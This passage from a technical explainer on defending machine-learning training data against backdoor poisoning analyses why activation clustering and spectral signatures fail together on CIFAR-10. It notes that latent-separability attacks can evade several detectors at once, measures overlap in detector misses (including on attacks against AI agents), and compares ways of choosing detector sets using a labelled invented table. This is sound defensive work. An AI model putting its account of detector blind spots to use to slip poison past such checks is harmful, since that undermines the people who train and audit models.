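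Tamang calls the spectral failure unexplained. The paper doesn't test the explanation suggested earlier, that the class average lies midway between the two groups, but a short calculation supports it. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the distance between the clean and poisoned averages along the main direction. The class average lies εΔ from the clean group and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. Ignoring the scatter within each group, the squared scores are

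clean: ε²Δ²  poisoned: (1 − ε)²Δ²

In CIFAR-10, the poisoned scores are 100 times the clean ones at 1% poison, four times the clean ones at 5%, and equal to them at 10%. Above 10%, the clean pictures would score higher. An AUC of 0.545 instead of 0.5 could mean that the two groups don't have exactly the same scatter.

Removing the size limit wouldn't be a good solution, because k-means also splits every clean class in two. Even with the limit, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 pictures in two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and none in the other three. Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

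### Why detectors fail together

In Tamang's pipeline, activation clustering and spectral signatures use the same layer of the same network, examine one class at a time and expect poison to be a minority of that class. *PiDAn* describes their strategies as similar. Both also need the network to have already separated the poison from the clean data. Tran and colleagues found that similar statistics don't work on the raw pictures. An attack that keeps the poison from standing out in the network's representations can therefore get past several such detectors at once, and *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows this with four.

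Combining detectors that give the same answers achieves little, whatever rule is used to combine them. *TAD* (2022) describes detectors that look for disguised attacks on a network intrusion system, each using one more layer of the same neural network than the previous detector. Three ways of combining them, including a majority vote, did about as well as a single detector, probably because the detectors agreed on most examples.

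A better partner for Tamang's detectors would not rely on the poisoned network's activations. One candidate is neighbour disagreement, using features from a network that never learned the suspect labels. At 10% poison, the attacker moved only about 11% of the pictures from each of the other classes into the target class. A relabelled picture of a truck would still have mostly correctly labelled trucks as neighbours, so the detector should work even though half of the target class is poison. Nobody has tested this on Tamang's data.

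### Measuring overlap

A table of detectors against attack families gives a first indication of which detectors miss the same attacks. The trainer subtracts each family's average from its column and then correlates the rows. The subtraction keeps hard families from making all the detectors look alike. In the results from Dadalto and colleagues, the adjusted rows for MSP and Doctor, which both use the network's output probabilities, have a correlation of 0.999, so running both adds almost nothing. MSP and KNN, which compares a picture's features with those of its nearest neighbours, have a correlation of about −0.7. These correlations are rough because the table has only eight columns.

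To measure overlap within a family, the trainer needs each detector's list of misses:

overlap = P(both miss) / (P(A misses) × P(B misses))

A value of 1 means that the misses are independent. A higher value means that the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and a lower one means that each tends to catch what the other misses. Among the 731 attacks on AI agents described earlier, the scanner missed 615, XGBoost missed 57 and both missed 49. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 48, so the overlap is 1.02. For the scanner and Qwen it is 0.94. The scanner added more to Qwen than to XGBoost mainly because Qwen had missed more attacks.

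Overlap has to be calculated separately for each attack family, at the thresholds the trainer will use. A pooled figure can hide a family that both detectors miss completely, like the 10% attack on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing a small set

If reviewers can look at 500 false flags in a dataset of 50,000, the total FPR can be 1%, shared among all the detectors. The trainer can start with the best single detector and repeatedly add the one with the highest marginal coverage, making all the thresholds stricter each time to keep the total at 1%. In this invented example, A and B detect dirty-label attacks, C detects dirty-label and label-only attacks a little less well, and D detects clean-label attacks. The detectors are independent, and a set of detectors flags a training example if any of them does.

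| Detectors | Dirty-label | Clean-label | Label-only | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.6% | 1% | 1% | 33.9% |
| B | 98.5% | 1% | 1% | 33.5% |
| C | 95.3% | 1% | 95.3% | 63.9% |
| D | 1% | 88.0% | 1% | 30.0% |
| C and A | 99.9% | 1% | 92.3% | 64.4% |
| C and D | 92.3% | 82.3% | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| C, D and A | 99.9% | 78.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| All four | 100% | 75.8% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

C and A have the best individual means but make a poor pair. The best addition to C is D, which has the worst mean. Adding A as well raises the mean slightly but lowers the TPR on clean-label attacks, so a trainer who worries most about the worst-detected attack family would use only C and D. Splitting the shares unequally, with 0.7% for D and 0.3% for C, raises the pair's lowest TPR from 82% to 85%.

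Real detectors are harder to choose between. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset of their 14 detectors and found that removing the worst one didn't necessarily help. Some detectors also can't use a small share of the false-alarm allowance. Reese and colleagues report that one team's detectors in the TrojAI contests output only 0.1 or 0.9, so nobody could set them to flag just 0.2% of clean cases.

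A trainer who has labelled examples of attacks can instead use them to learn how to combine the detectors. Reese and colleagues trained a small decision tree on the outputs of many TrojAI detectors. The tree runs one detector on each model and then, depending on its result, one of two others. This saves computing time, but the tree learns only which detectors work on the attacks in its training set.

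Choosing from a table has the same weakness. Suppose the trainer in the invented example had never tested a label-only attack. Detector A would then have the best mean over the other two families, D would be the best addition, and adding C would lower the mean. The trainer would run A and D and catch 1% of the poison in a label-only attack.
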